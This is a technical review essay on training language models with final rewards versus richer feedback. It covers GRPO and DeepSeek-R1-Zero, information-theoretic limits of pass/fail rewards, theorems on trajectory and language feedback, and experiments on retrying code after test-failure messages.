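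R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through several more stages of training. Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next came supervised training on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the previous stage. A last round of reinforcement learning added learned reward models for general requests. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but its rating on the programming site Codeforces was much higher, at 2029 compared with R1-Zero's 1444. Because of R1's additional training, only R1-Zero's results show what final rewards can do alone.

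R1-Zero may have owed some of its reasoning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rather than to the reward. When Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning, it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. In R1-Zero's own answers, such reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's pretraining data included a good deal of reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models that had ended up on web pages. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the averaging over tokens inflated the length of R1-Zero's answers, although the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include this averaging.

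An earlier result in *DeepSeekMath* supports the same conclusion. GRPO training made the model more accurate when its most common answer out of several was scored, but no more likely to produce at least one correct answer among them. Training had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. This result may not apply to R1-Zero, which was a much larger experiment. Still, R1-Zero began with a base model that could already solve some of the problems, and GRPO needs occasional correct answers to start learning. R1-Zero shows that final rewards can be enough for a capable base model, but not that they work better than the alternatives, because DeepSeek published no matching run with intermediate feedback.

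### Use since DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used GRPO before R1, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use for V3 and its predecessor, V2. The developers of Yuan3.0 Flash, an open model for business use released in January 2026, trained it with a modified form of DAPO. They kept the group comparison and the resampling, and added protection against extreme probability ratios, which can destabilize large-model training. In a survey of work up to July 2026, Zhang finds that reinforcement learning for language models relies increasingly on sparse final rewards.

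The approach was still in use after R1, but one model and a survey aren't enough to establish how developers train the strongest open-weight models today. Even knowing that they use a group-relative algorithm wouldn't show that they rely only on final rewards, since such an algorithm can also compare rewards that include bonuses for individual steps.

### Equal credit for every token

The main objection to GRPO is that it punishes correct steps in failed answers and rewards wrong steps in successful ones, as the remainder task illustrated. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this from the policy gradient in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. With a single final reward and a baseline that depends only on the prompt, the advantage is the same at every position in the answer.

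Defenders reply that these errors average out over many answers, but the number needed can be large. Suppose half of a policy's answers to some kind of problem include a useful check. Answers with the check succeed 30% of the time and answers without it 20%, so the baseline is 0.25. An answer with the check gets an advantage of +0.75 when it succeeds and −0.25 when it fails. Training therefore discourages the check in 70% of the answers that contain it, although the average advantage of those answers is +0.05, which correctly favors the check.

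The standard deviation of a single push is about 0.46, nine times the average. It takes about 340 answers containing the check for the average push to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. If the check raised the success rate by one percentage point instead of ten, it would take about 30,000 answers. Most steps in a long solution make only a small difference to the result, so the model learns them most slowly from final rewards.

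R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million answers, each of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long. Not counting the base model, training took about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A large laboratory can easily afford this for mathematics problems whose answers can be checked instantly. The same number of attempts would cost far more on tasks where each attempt takes an hour of work in a real environment.

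Larger groups reduce the noise but don't separate good tokens from bad. Mishra and colleagues measured the updates from individual answers while training a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. With groups of four and of eight, the updates varied along only about two main directions. The model learned faster with larger groups. The additional answers improved the estimate of those directions but added little information of a new kind.

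Averaging also can't correct an error that doesn't affect the reward. If a faulty argument reaches the right number as often as a sound one, both have the same average advantage, and no amount of sampling will train the policy to favor the sound one.

A method can divide credit more finely without intermediate feedback. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) keep the final reward but estimate how much each token influenced the final answer. They then shift the advantage toward influential tokens while keeping its total the same. This clearly beat a strong version of GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, so giving every token equal credit misses some possible improvement even where GRPO works well. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter rollouts. Over dozens of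 turns, another problem is that a baseline computed from the prompt alone doesn't reflect how the task has gone so far.

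## How much a single final reward can tell the learner

Better credit assignment would not remove the bottleneck that Hübotter and colleagues object to, because a single pass or fail contains very little information. The argument that this holds back learning has four premises:

1. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout was.
2. Error messages and other intermediate feedback carry more information that is relevant to the task.
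3. The policy can extract this information and learn from it.
4. The improvement lasts when the messages are no longer there.

If all four claims are true, training on final results alone takes more rollouts than necessary to reach a given first-attempt accuracy. We can test the claims about how much information each kind of feedback contains mathematically, but we need experiments to find out whether a real language model can extract that information and whether the improvement lasts.

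### The information in a pass or a failure

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely than the other, the question has less to reveal. For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, the average information in one result is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Average information per rollout |
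|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred rollouts. Each failure carries only about 0.014 bits, because failure was already likely. If the problem has only one correct answer, showing it to the policy would provide all 6.6 bits at once. The table is symmetrical, so a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time is just as uninformative as one that it solves 1% of the time. For the same reason, groups of answers to very easy or very hard problems often give no signal.

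The one-bit limit applies to results with two possible values. A terminal reward with eleven levels could carry up to 3.5 bits.

### Estimates for whole training runs

John Schulman extended this kind of count to whole training runs in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. How small that set can be depends on how much information training has to store.

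In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the rewards supplied 320,000 bits. By the same count, the rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. A written solution can supply far more than one bit. Language models typically have a prediction error of around one bit per token, so a solution of 5,000 tokens could supply about 5,000 bits, although a model that memorized all of them would store far more than it needs to solve similar problems.

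The argument for one bit per rollout follows from the form of the policy-gradient update. The algorithm can compute the gradient of a rollout's log-probability without knowing how the rollout scored, so everything that the resulting update $g$ reveals about the reward function comes through the advantage $A$. If $R$ is the unknown reward function and $I$ measures the information that one quantity gives about another, then

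$$I(g; R \mid \text{training so far}) \le H(A),$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. A larger model or a longer answer does not raise this limit.

In the experiment, training only the 3 million weights of the smallest LoRA worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the estimate but does not confirm the figure of one bit, because 3 million weights can store much more than 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines also presents the count as a maximum. A policy that never earns a reward learns nothing, and an algorithm that learned to predict the environment's replies could extract more from each rollout than a policy gradient does.

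The inequality also assumes that the text of the rollout does not depend on the reward function, which is true when the policy writes a single answer. But in the remainder task, the policy reads test results between attempts, and the same tests help determine the reward. The later programs depend on what the tests require, so the gradient itself can contain information about the reward function. The one-bit limit therefore fits a single response to a mathematics problem better than a rollout in which the policy sees feedback.

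### Why a few bits can be enough

The openly speculative essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that the number of bits a model receives is a poor measure of their value, which could explain how R1-Zero improved so much on the AIME with only two-thirds of a megabyte. When a model learns to predict text, most of the information concerns wording and other details that barely affect whether it can solve a problem. A final reward supplies much less information, but all of it concerns success at the task.

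As evidence, the essay points out that reinforcement learning works better than repeatedly training a model to imitate its own successful answers, even though imitation gives a training signal for every token. But both methods learn from the same pass-or-fail results. The model wrote the answers itself, so the only new information about the task is that they passed. The comparison shows that the number of training signals is a bad measure of information, but it doesn't show that sparse feedback is better than rich feedback.

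Other work also separates the amount of information from its usefulness. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) relates an agent's data efficiency to what information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes that a learner may receive information it cannot use. An entropy calculation therefore gives only an upper limit on what a policy can learn from its rewards, and the policy may learn much less.

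The limit on how much information a final reward can carry matters most when a policy has a lot to learn. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that final rewards could not teach a model language from scratch. They work when pretraining has already brought the model close to the required behavior, so that a few bits of relevant information are enough to teach it the rest.

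### What an error message adds

Suppose one line of a 32-line program is faulty, and the policy assigns each line the same probability of being the faulty one. A message that identifies the line supplies five bits of information, since $2^5 = 32$, while a pass-or-fail result supplies at most one. The type of error and the input that caused it may narrow down the repair further.

A long message can carry little useful information. An error report can include hundreds of words that are the same after every crash, and the policy learns nothing from text it could have predicted. Other parts, such as the time of the crash, are unpredictable but irrelevant. Many messages do carry more relevant information than a single final reward, but this has to be checked for each environment.

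How much a learner gains from a message also depends on what the learner could have worked out alone. Anyone who reads the first program in the remainder task carefully can see that it will divide by zero, so the crash message would give a perfect reasoner no information. The message is useful to the policy that wrote the program because that policy missed the error. The final reward would also give a perfect reasoner no information, because it would already know whether its program was correct.

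### Ten hidden choices

A small puzzle shows how much the form of feedback can matter. A learner has to find ten hidden yes-or-no choices, and all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. It submits a complete guess, receives feedback, and repeats until all ten choices are right.

| Feedback on each guess | Average information from the first guess | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all ten choices are right | 0.011 bits | 1,024 |
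| How many choices are right | 2.7 bits | 11 |
| Which choice is the first wrong one | 2.0 bits | 11 |
| The full correct answer | 10 bits | 2 |

With all-or-nothing feedback, each failure rules out one combination and leaves the rest equally likely. The learner can only try combinations one by one, which takes about 512 guesses on average and 1,024 at worst.

If the feedback is the number of correct choices, the learner can start by guessing "no" for all ten choices and then change one choice at a time. If the count goes up, the change was right, and if it goes down, the learner changes that choice back. After nine tests, the learner can work out the tenth choice from the original count, and the eleventh guess is correct. Feedback that identifies the first wrong choice is simpler to use, because the learner just reverses that choice and tries again. This takes at most eleven guesses, and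 six on average, because about half of the initial choices are already right.

With twenty choices, a learner could need more than a million guesses under all-or-nothing feedback, but at most 21 if told either the count or the first error after each guess. This gap grows exponentially with the length of the task. The feedback doesn't have to be text to produce it, since the count is a single number given after the whole guess. The count works well because every choice contributes to it separately. The share of tests that a program passes is a much less reliable guide, as the comparison of near misses and dead ends showed.

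### Theorems on language feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its main example, an agent must find a hidden solution of $L$ steps, each with $|S|$ possible versions. The paper measures difficulty roughly by how many attempts the agent can make and still be uncertain about the reward of the next one.

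| Feedback | Difficulty, up to a constant factor | With 10 steps and 10 versions of each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 10 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 100 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 10 |
| The whole solution | constant | constant |

A message that locates the first error lets the agent solve one step at a time, but the agent still has to try the possible versions of that step. A message that also corrects the error removes this search. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that learning from feedback is no harder, by their measure, than learning from the reward if the feedback distinguishes between explanations of the task that imply different rewards. If the feedback is random text, the difficulty by this measure is infinite.

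The proofs assume that the agent can judge whether a possible explanation of the task fits the feedback, and can work out from an explanation how much reward each action would earn. They also assume that the true explanation is among those the agent considers, and that the feedback is not misleading on average. The theorem therefore assumes that the learner can extract the information in the feedback, which is one of the points in dispute. It also concerns an agent that attempts one task repeatedly without changing any weights, so it doesn't address whether an improvement lasts. In tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, an algorithm based on the theory earned more reward than ordinary prompting. Both approaches used language feedback, so the tests did not measure the advantage of language feedback over a numerical reward.

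### Learning from stored rollouts

Theorists began to study learning from one score per rollout before it became a standard way to train language models. In 2021, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor analyzed "trajectory feedback", and Chatterji and colleagues analyzed "once-per-episode feedback". Much of this early work assumed that rewards had a simple structure, such as a linear one. More recent theorems cover broader classes of rewards and compare final feedback with feedback on each step.

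In offline learning, the learner has a fixed collection of past rollouts and cannot try anything new. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that final rewards can be enough in this setting. Their method looks for a reward function for individual steps such that the step rewards in each rollout add up to its recorded total. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the data to an ordinary algorithm that requires step rewards.

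This can work because different rollouts pass through the same situations. Suppose a journey has two halves, with a choice between roads A and B in the first and between C and D in the second. Journeys A–C and B–C differ only in the first half, so comparing their totals shows how much better A is than B. With $n$ stored rollouts of $T$ steps each, the error in estimating how well a policy would do is at most about

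$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is large if the policy often takes an action that the stored rollouts rarely include in the same situation. The theorem assumes that the final reward is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Under these conditions, final feedback needs more data than step feedback by at most a factor that grows as a power of $T$, not exponentially.

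Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine more exactly how much data a learner needs when it gets only one score per rollout. In the hardest cases, it needs on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward. Earlier work had put the minimum at $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ when every step has a reward. For a task of 20 steps, the extra factor of $T$ means roughly 20 times as much data. The hard cases in the proof have only two actions per step and no uncertainty about what an action leads to, so the difficulty comes from compressing many step rewards into one score.

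Ren and Xie prove that if the reward is 1 only when all $T$ steps succeed, the number of rollouts a learner needs can grow as $2^T$, even when the data cover every action that the best policy takes. Each correct step appears often in the data, but almost no rollout contains all of them, so nearly every recorded reward is 0. For 30 steps, their bound implies that a learner may need more than 260 million rollouts to be sure of coming within one-eighth of the best possible success rate. Many real tasks lie between this all-or-nothing reward and a sum of rewards for each step, because a policy can often notice a mistake and repair it later.

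### Learning by exploration

A policy in training usually generates its own rollouts, so the learner can collect information it lacks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that final rewards can be enough in this setting too. Their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, T^3/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, where $d$ reflects the complexity of the functions it must learn. This is within about a factor of $T$ of a comparable result for step rewards.

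The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if one well-chosen mixture of experience would include every situation and action that the candidate policies are likely to produce. The learner's candidate functions must include the true rewards and values, and must stay accurate when the algorithm works backward from the value of one step to that of the step before. Even then, the algorithm has to learn the rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues show that first fitting a reward model and then exploring with it can leave the learner permanently unable to gather useful data.

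They also prove that learning from step feedback can take exponentially fewer rollouts than learning from a final reward, even in a task with only two steps. The learner knows in advance what each action leads to, and the rewards follow a fairly simple formula with $d$ unknown numbers. With a reward after each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts are enough. With only the total, the number grows exponentially in $d$, because finding a good action becomes as hard as a search in which almost all actions earn the same reward and only those close to the best one earn more.

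### Starting from a pretrained model

Several assumptions behind these theorems fail for a language model. In the worst cases, the learner has no useful idea of which answers are likely, but a pretrained policy starts far from random guessing. Suppose the policy already makes each of the ten hidden choices correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all ten right in 35% of attempts, so it needs about three attempts on average to succeed. But this advantage fades as tasks get longer. With a hundred such choices, the policy would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts.

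The guarantee for stored data is also much less useful for language models. It depends on many rollouts passing through the same situation, but a language model's situation at any point is the whole text so far. Two answers with different openings therefore never share a situation afterward, even if they reach the same intermediate result. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, with tokens as actions, their coverage condition essentially becomes a condition on whole rollouts. That condition is very hard to meet because small differences at each token multiply. If a new policy makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely than the old one did, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

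The theorems also describe what a suitable algorithm could learn from the data. GRPO is not such an algorithm, because it doesn't infer which step rewards would explain the totals. Jia and colleagues suspect that any practical benefit of step feedback comes from such algorithmic limitations. They offer a partial remedy for tasks that the learner can restart from the middle, as a language model can by continuing from any point in its text. The learner runs the task to the end several times from there to estimate how much each action raises or lowers the expected final reward. They prove that using this difference, called the advantage, as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas using the expected final reward itself can make a worse policy look best.

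Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, include the pretrained starting point directly in their analysis. They study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, the number of rewards needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ is, up to logarithmic factors,

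$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the correct tokens stand out from the alternatives. A base model that succeeds one time in four therefore makes final rewards practical, whatever the length of the response. If the base model does no better than chance on responses of $N$ tokens with $k$ options each, $1/\alpha$ becomes $k^N$. With a check after every token, the corresponding term is only $Nk$. For ten yes-or-no choices, these terms are 1,024 and 20.

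Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do much better with final rewards in the worst case. In their simulation, training on final rewards left the average success rate at zero on prompts where the base model had almost no chance of success, while training on rewards for each token raised it. They also compared the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Further training had made correct answers more likely overall, but both versions had an estimated success rate of zero on a small share of the problems.

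Real training may be less constrained than the worst case suggests, because practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until final rewards become useful there too. Real problems also usually have many acceptable answers, so the policy is more likely to find one by chance.

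## Showing the model its test results between attempts

According to the theorems on language feedback, an agent that can extract the information in an error message may need far fewer attempts than one that sees only a reward. Programming tasks are a good test of whether real language models can do this, because running a failed program usually produces a detailed message. The simplest way to use the message is to add it to the prompt and let the model try again.

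### How retries change the task

The policy reads a problem $x$ and writes a program $y_1$. If a test fails, the environment appends a message $f_1$, and the policy writes a second program $y_2$ with $x$, $y_1$ and $f_1$ in its context. This repeats until a program passes or the attempts run out. The reward can still be a single number for the last program.

For a rollout of $H$ attempts, the policy gradient is

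$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_{h,t} \mid x, y_1, f_1, \dots, y_{h-1}, f_{h-1}, y_{h,<t}\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{h,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $h$, $y_{h,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it in that attempt, and $A_h$ is the attempt's advantage. The messages appear only to the right of the vertical bar, so the update changes how the policy responds to a message, not how likely the message is. If second programs that start their loop at one tend to succeed after a division-by-zero message, the update makes such programs more likely in that context.

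Training code applies a mask to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The mask gives tokens that the policy wrote a weight of 1 and all other tokens, including test results, a weight of 0. Without the mask, a successful rollout would also train the policy to write error messages such as "division by zero" after its own programs.

Text copied from an earlier attempt also needs to be excluded from the loss. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to repair real software, and the prompt for each second attempt includes a copy of the failed repair. The copy has a weight of 0, so the failed repair affects the loss only in the attempt that produced it.

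### The RLEF experiment

Gehring and colleagues tested this set-up in 2024 and called it reinforcement learning with execution feedback (RLEF). They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Both are far behind current models, so the scores are outdated, but the experiment included several controls that are still useful.

The rules were the same as in the remainder task. The policy had up to three attempts and stopped early once a program passed the public tests. The final reward was 1 or −1 based on the public and private tests, with 0.2 subtracted for each response without valid code. If a program failed a public test, the policy received a message with the test's input and either the expected and actual outputs, an error report, or a note that the program took too long or ran out of memory. The message ended with "Give it another try."

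Training used PPO with a critic on about 12,700 programming competition problems from CodeContests. On 165 test problems, with up to three attempts each, the 8B model's score rose from 10.5% to 16.0% and the 70B model's from 27.5% to 40.1%. The last figure is 40.1% in the paper's tables but 38.0% in two places in its text. Either is higher than the 29% scored by AlphaCodium, an earlier system that led GPT-4 through a hand-designed series of steps. AlphaCodium made five submissions per problem, chosen from 100 samples, while the trained 70B model made one submission after writing at most three programs.

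The gain was much smaller when the models could write more programs. With ten submissions chosen from 100 programs, training raised the 70B model's score from 50.3% to 54.5%. Much of the gain at three programs probably came from problems that the original model could already solve by writing many more. Gehring and colleagues also suspect that training made the model's answers less varied, which would reduce the benefit of a large sample.

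Training the models to imitate correct programs did not have the same effect. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful rollouts from the original 70B model and trained both models to reproduce the final, correct programs in them. With retries, the 8B model then scored 10.0% and the 70B model 27.2%, slightly less than before.

### Retries compared with independent attempts

Models often score much higher when they retry after seeing compiler messages or test results. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), which tests models on the programming language of the software company SAP, GPT-5's score rose from 19% to 53% after two rounds of compiler messages. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), one retry with test results brought the share of correct and secure programs above 90% for most of the models. But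 a second attempt can also succeed by luck, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

To separate them, Gehring and colleagues compared retries with independent attempts, in which the model writes three programs without seeing any messages. In both cases the score is the share of test problems solved by one program out of at most three. (Repeated estimates of the same score in the paper differ by a few tenths of a point.)

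| Model | Independent attempts | Retries with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

The original Llama models and GPT-4o did about as well without the messages as with them. The Llama models often submitted the same program again, even after a message showed an error. After RLEF training, retrying scored higher than independent attempts, by 6.3 points for the 8B model and 9.8 points for the 70B model. Retrying also took fewer programs on average, because a rollout ended as soon as a program passed the public tests.

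In October 2026, Liufu and colleagues reported the same pattern for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. They trained one version with GRPO on independent attempts and another to retry after a failure, starting from a fresh copy of the software with the failed repair and the test output in its prompt. Given two attempts, the original model and the GRPO version did worse when retrying than when making independent attempts, while the version trained on retries did better when retrying.

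| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within two attempts | First failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| Independent attempts | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Retries after failure | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Each attempt in this experiment is long, and the model inspects files, edits code and runs commands along the way. All three versions therefore read plenty of feedback within an attempt, but only the last had practice using the result of one complete attempt in the next. Unlike Gehring and colleagues, Liufu and colleagues reward each attempt separately, so their result is stronger evidence for training on retries in general than for using a single final reward.

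A reward closer to RLEF's gave weaker results. *MURPHY* (2025) compared its own method with a baseline that used GRPO with two attempts, masked messages and a final reward for the whole rollout. The table shows scores with up to three attempts on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems.

| Model | HumanEval, before and after training | MBPP, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
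| OLMo-2 7B | 46.0% → 41.9% | 29.6% → 33.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.1% → 82.1% | 53.9% → 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5% → 93.8% | 70.9% → 71.4% |

This training used only 1,000 problems, less than a tenth as many as RLEF, so it may have been too short to teach much. Qwen3-4B also had little room to improve on HumanEval. Even before training, its MBPP score rose from 52.1% with one attempt to 70.9% with three, so newer models may start with some of the skill that the Llama models had to learn. But without a comparison with independent attempts, we can't tell how much of this rise came from the messages.

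In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for recent models, giving each up to five attempts. On a benchmark of specialist reasoning, models solved at most about 14% of the tasks with independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% when a language model criticized each failed answer. On 40 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 points when the models saw details of the failed tests.

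The finding that models barely gain from retries without special training no longer holds for released models in general. Some now use feedback very well, while others still resubmit the same answer or break something that worked before. Developers may already train these models on retries, so the results don't show that the skill appears without such training. The test details can also include expected outputs, which may make retries easier than they would be for a model whose user has no complete set of tests.

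### Training with the messages withheld

The most direct way to test the effect of discarding feedback is to train a policy on the same kind of task without the feedback messages. Gehring and colleagues did this with the 8B model. After each program, they asked for another with the same words, "Give it another try", but left out the test results and kept the reward for the final program.

| Training of the 8B model | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
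|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| One attempt | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Three attempts, messages withheld | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Up to three attempts, with messages | 17.2% | 16.0% |

Without the messages, training on three attempts did no better on the test problems than training on one. The full method's lead of 5.1 points is about eight of the 165 problems. It led the version without messages by a similar margin on the 117 validation problems, which Gehring and colleagues also used to choose which version of each model to keep.

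Besides the messages, the two three-attempt conditions differ in when a rollout stopped and which program counted. In the full method, a rollout stopped when a program passed the public tests, and that program counted. In the condition without messages, the policy always had to write three programs, and only the last one counted, so a correct first program earned nothing if the policy then changed it into a wrong one. The request to try again also followed correct programs, so the policy couldn't infer from it that its program had failed. Some of the 5.1 points may come from these differences and not from the content of the messages. Gehring and colleagues also don't specify whether the model trained without messages received them during testing.

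A cleaner control would keep the stopping rule and tell the policy only that its program had failed. Liufu and colleagues used a version of this control in training. It started a second attempt only after a failure and kept the same rewards, but removed the failed repair and the test output from the prompt. Including this information improved recovery beyond what the additional attempts alone achieved. In a separate comparison at test time, showing the failed repair with the test output worked better than showing the failed repair alone. These results support the view that the content of the messages matters, though Yen and colleagues found that the benefit of informative feedback depends on the benchmark and the model.

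One contrary result comes from supervised training. *Beyond Code Pairs* (2025) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on dialogues in which models translate Fortran programs into C++ and correct their mistakes. Removing the results of running the code from these dialogues lowered the share of translations that passed unit tests only from 74.10% to 73.93%. But the dialogues still included the debugging, so the model could learn from corrections that the removed results had prompted. In reinforcement learning, a policy that never sees such results has to find the corrections without them.

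### Whether the trained model reads the messages

A model could also do better on retries without using the messages, by learning to write a different program each time. After RLEF training, the Llama models did make larger changes between attempts. To find out whether the messages guided these changes, Gehring and colleagues replaced them during evaluation with results from a wrong program for an unrelated problem. The rollout still ended when the model's own program passed the public tests.

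With these random messages, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. A rollout was less likely to end with a correct program than with real messages, and the gap widened as the number of allowed attempts grew. But the chance that at least one of ten final programs was correct fell only slightly. Without useful messages, the models apparently tried a series of varied programs, which can still succeed given enough tries.

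This test shows that the trained models respond to the messages, but it probably exaggerates how much the messages help, because an irrelevant message can mislead a model that might do better with no message. The test also covers only how a trained model uses messages. The experiment that withheld messages during training addresses whether the model needed them to learn.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reliance on messages in newer models. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests for each problem, so that a correct program could receive a message that it was wrong. After one retry, the accuracy of a version of Qwen3 8B trained only on single attempts fell from 43.4% to 41.0%. A version with additional training on retries fell from 47.0% to 41.5%, and GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4%. Training on retries can therefore make a model more vulnerable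 to false messages as well as better at using true ones. When the training included false test results, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.6% after the first retry, even though some of the messages were still wrong.

More detailed messages do not help every model. Gehring and colleagues ran each program on 20 tests, including private ones, and showed the trained models up to eight failures at a time. The 70B model's test score rose from 38.0% to 41.2%, but the 8B model's fell from 16.0% to 14.4%. Both models improved on the validation problems.

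### Whether first attempts improve

A policy that has learned from thousands of error messages might also make fewer errors in its first program. The final reward encourages this only in part. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the policy repairs a failed first attempt with probability $r$. The chance of success within the rollout is then

$$S = p + (1-p)\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial p} = 1 - r.$$

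Raising first-attempt accuracy by one point raises the final success rate by 0.8 points if the policy repairs a fifth of its failures, but by only 0.2 points if it repairs four-fifths of them. So as the policy gets better at using messages, training rewards improvements to the first attempt less. A worse first attempt would raise the final success rate only if it made repair more likely, for instance by producing a more informative message.

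*MusaCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code for graphics processors. It argues that rewarding only the final or best attempt would encourage the model to make weak first attempts and then rely heavily on feedback. Each additional attempt also takes time to compile, run and check. *MusaCoder* therefore bases its reward mainly on the first attempt and uses the later ones as extra information about what could have worked.

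The evidence from RLEF is mixed. Its closest measure of first-attempt accuracy is the share of problems solved by one program selected from three independent ones:

| Training | 8B, validation | 8B, test | 70B, validation | 70B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 11.6% | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| One attempt | 10.3% | 9.9% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| Up to three attempts, with messages | 16.2% | 9.5% | 25.8% | 30.3% |

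Training on one attempt raised the 70B model's test score without retries, and raised its score with retries from 27.5% to 32.9%. It lowered the 8B model's score without retries and barely changed its score with retries, from 10.5% to 10.9%. Training with retries also improved the 70B model's independent attempts at the test problems and made the 8B model's worse.

The experiment doesn't settle whether either model carries the skill over to its first attempts, because it uses so few problems and the test and validation scores disagree so much. Only the larger model seems to carry it over on the test problems, but on the validation problems the 8B model gains 6.8 points and the 70B model almost none. After training, both models' first responses produced fewer wrong outputs on the public tests, but more of their programs ran out of time.

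Newer studies also have mixed results. In a study by Liufu and colleagues, a model trained with retries solved 41.7% of repairs on its first attempt, compared with 38.9% for a model trained on independent attempts. But both methods used the same number of first attempts in training, and the retry method added a second attempt after each failure, so the retry-trained model had more data to learn from. During the first 70 training steps, the two models succeeded about equally often on their first attempts.

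Chen and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems, to measure how much retry training improved models that had already learned from single attempts. For Qwen3 8B, first-attempt accuracy rose from 29.8% to 30.8%, while accuracy after one retry rose from 32.0% to 36.0%. For an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its answers), accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the first attempt and 3.2 points after one retry. Some of the improvement may come from training for longer.

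*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) compared single-attempt and multi-attempt training of a 32-billion-parameter model that writes programs for graphics processors. With one attempt each, the single-attempt version did slightly better. With 16 rollouts of eight attempts, both versions found a correct program for 82% of the tasks, but practicing retries made the working programs faster. The fastest programs from the multi-attempt version averaged 1.10 times the speed of a standard implementation, compared with 0.85 times for the single-attempt version.

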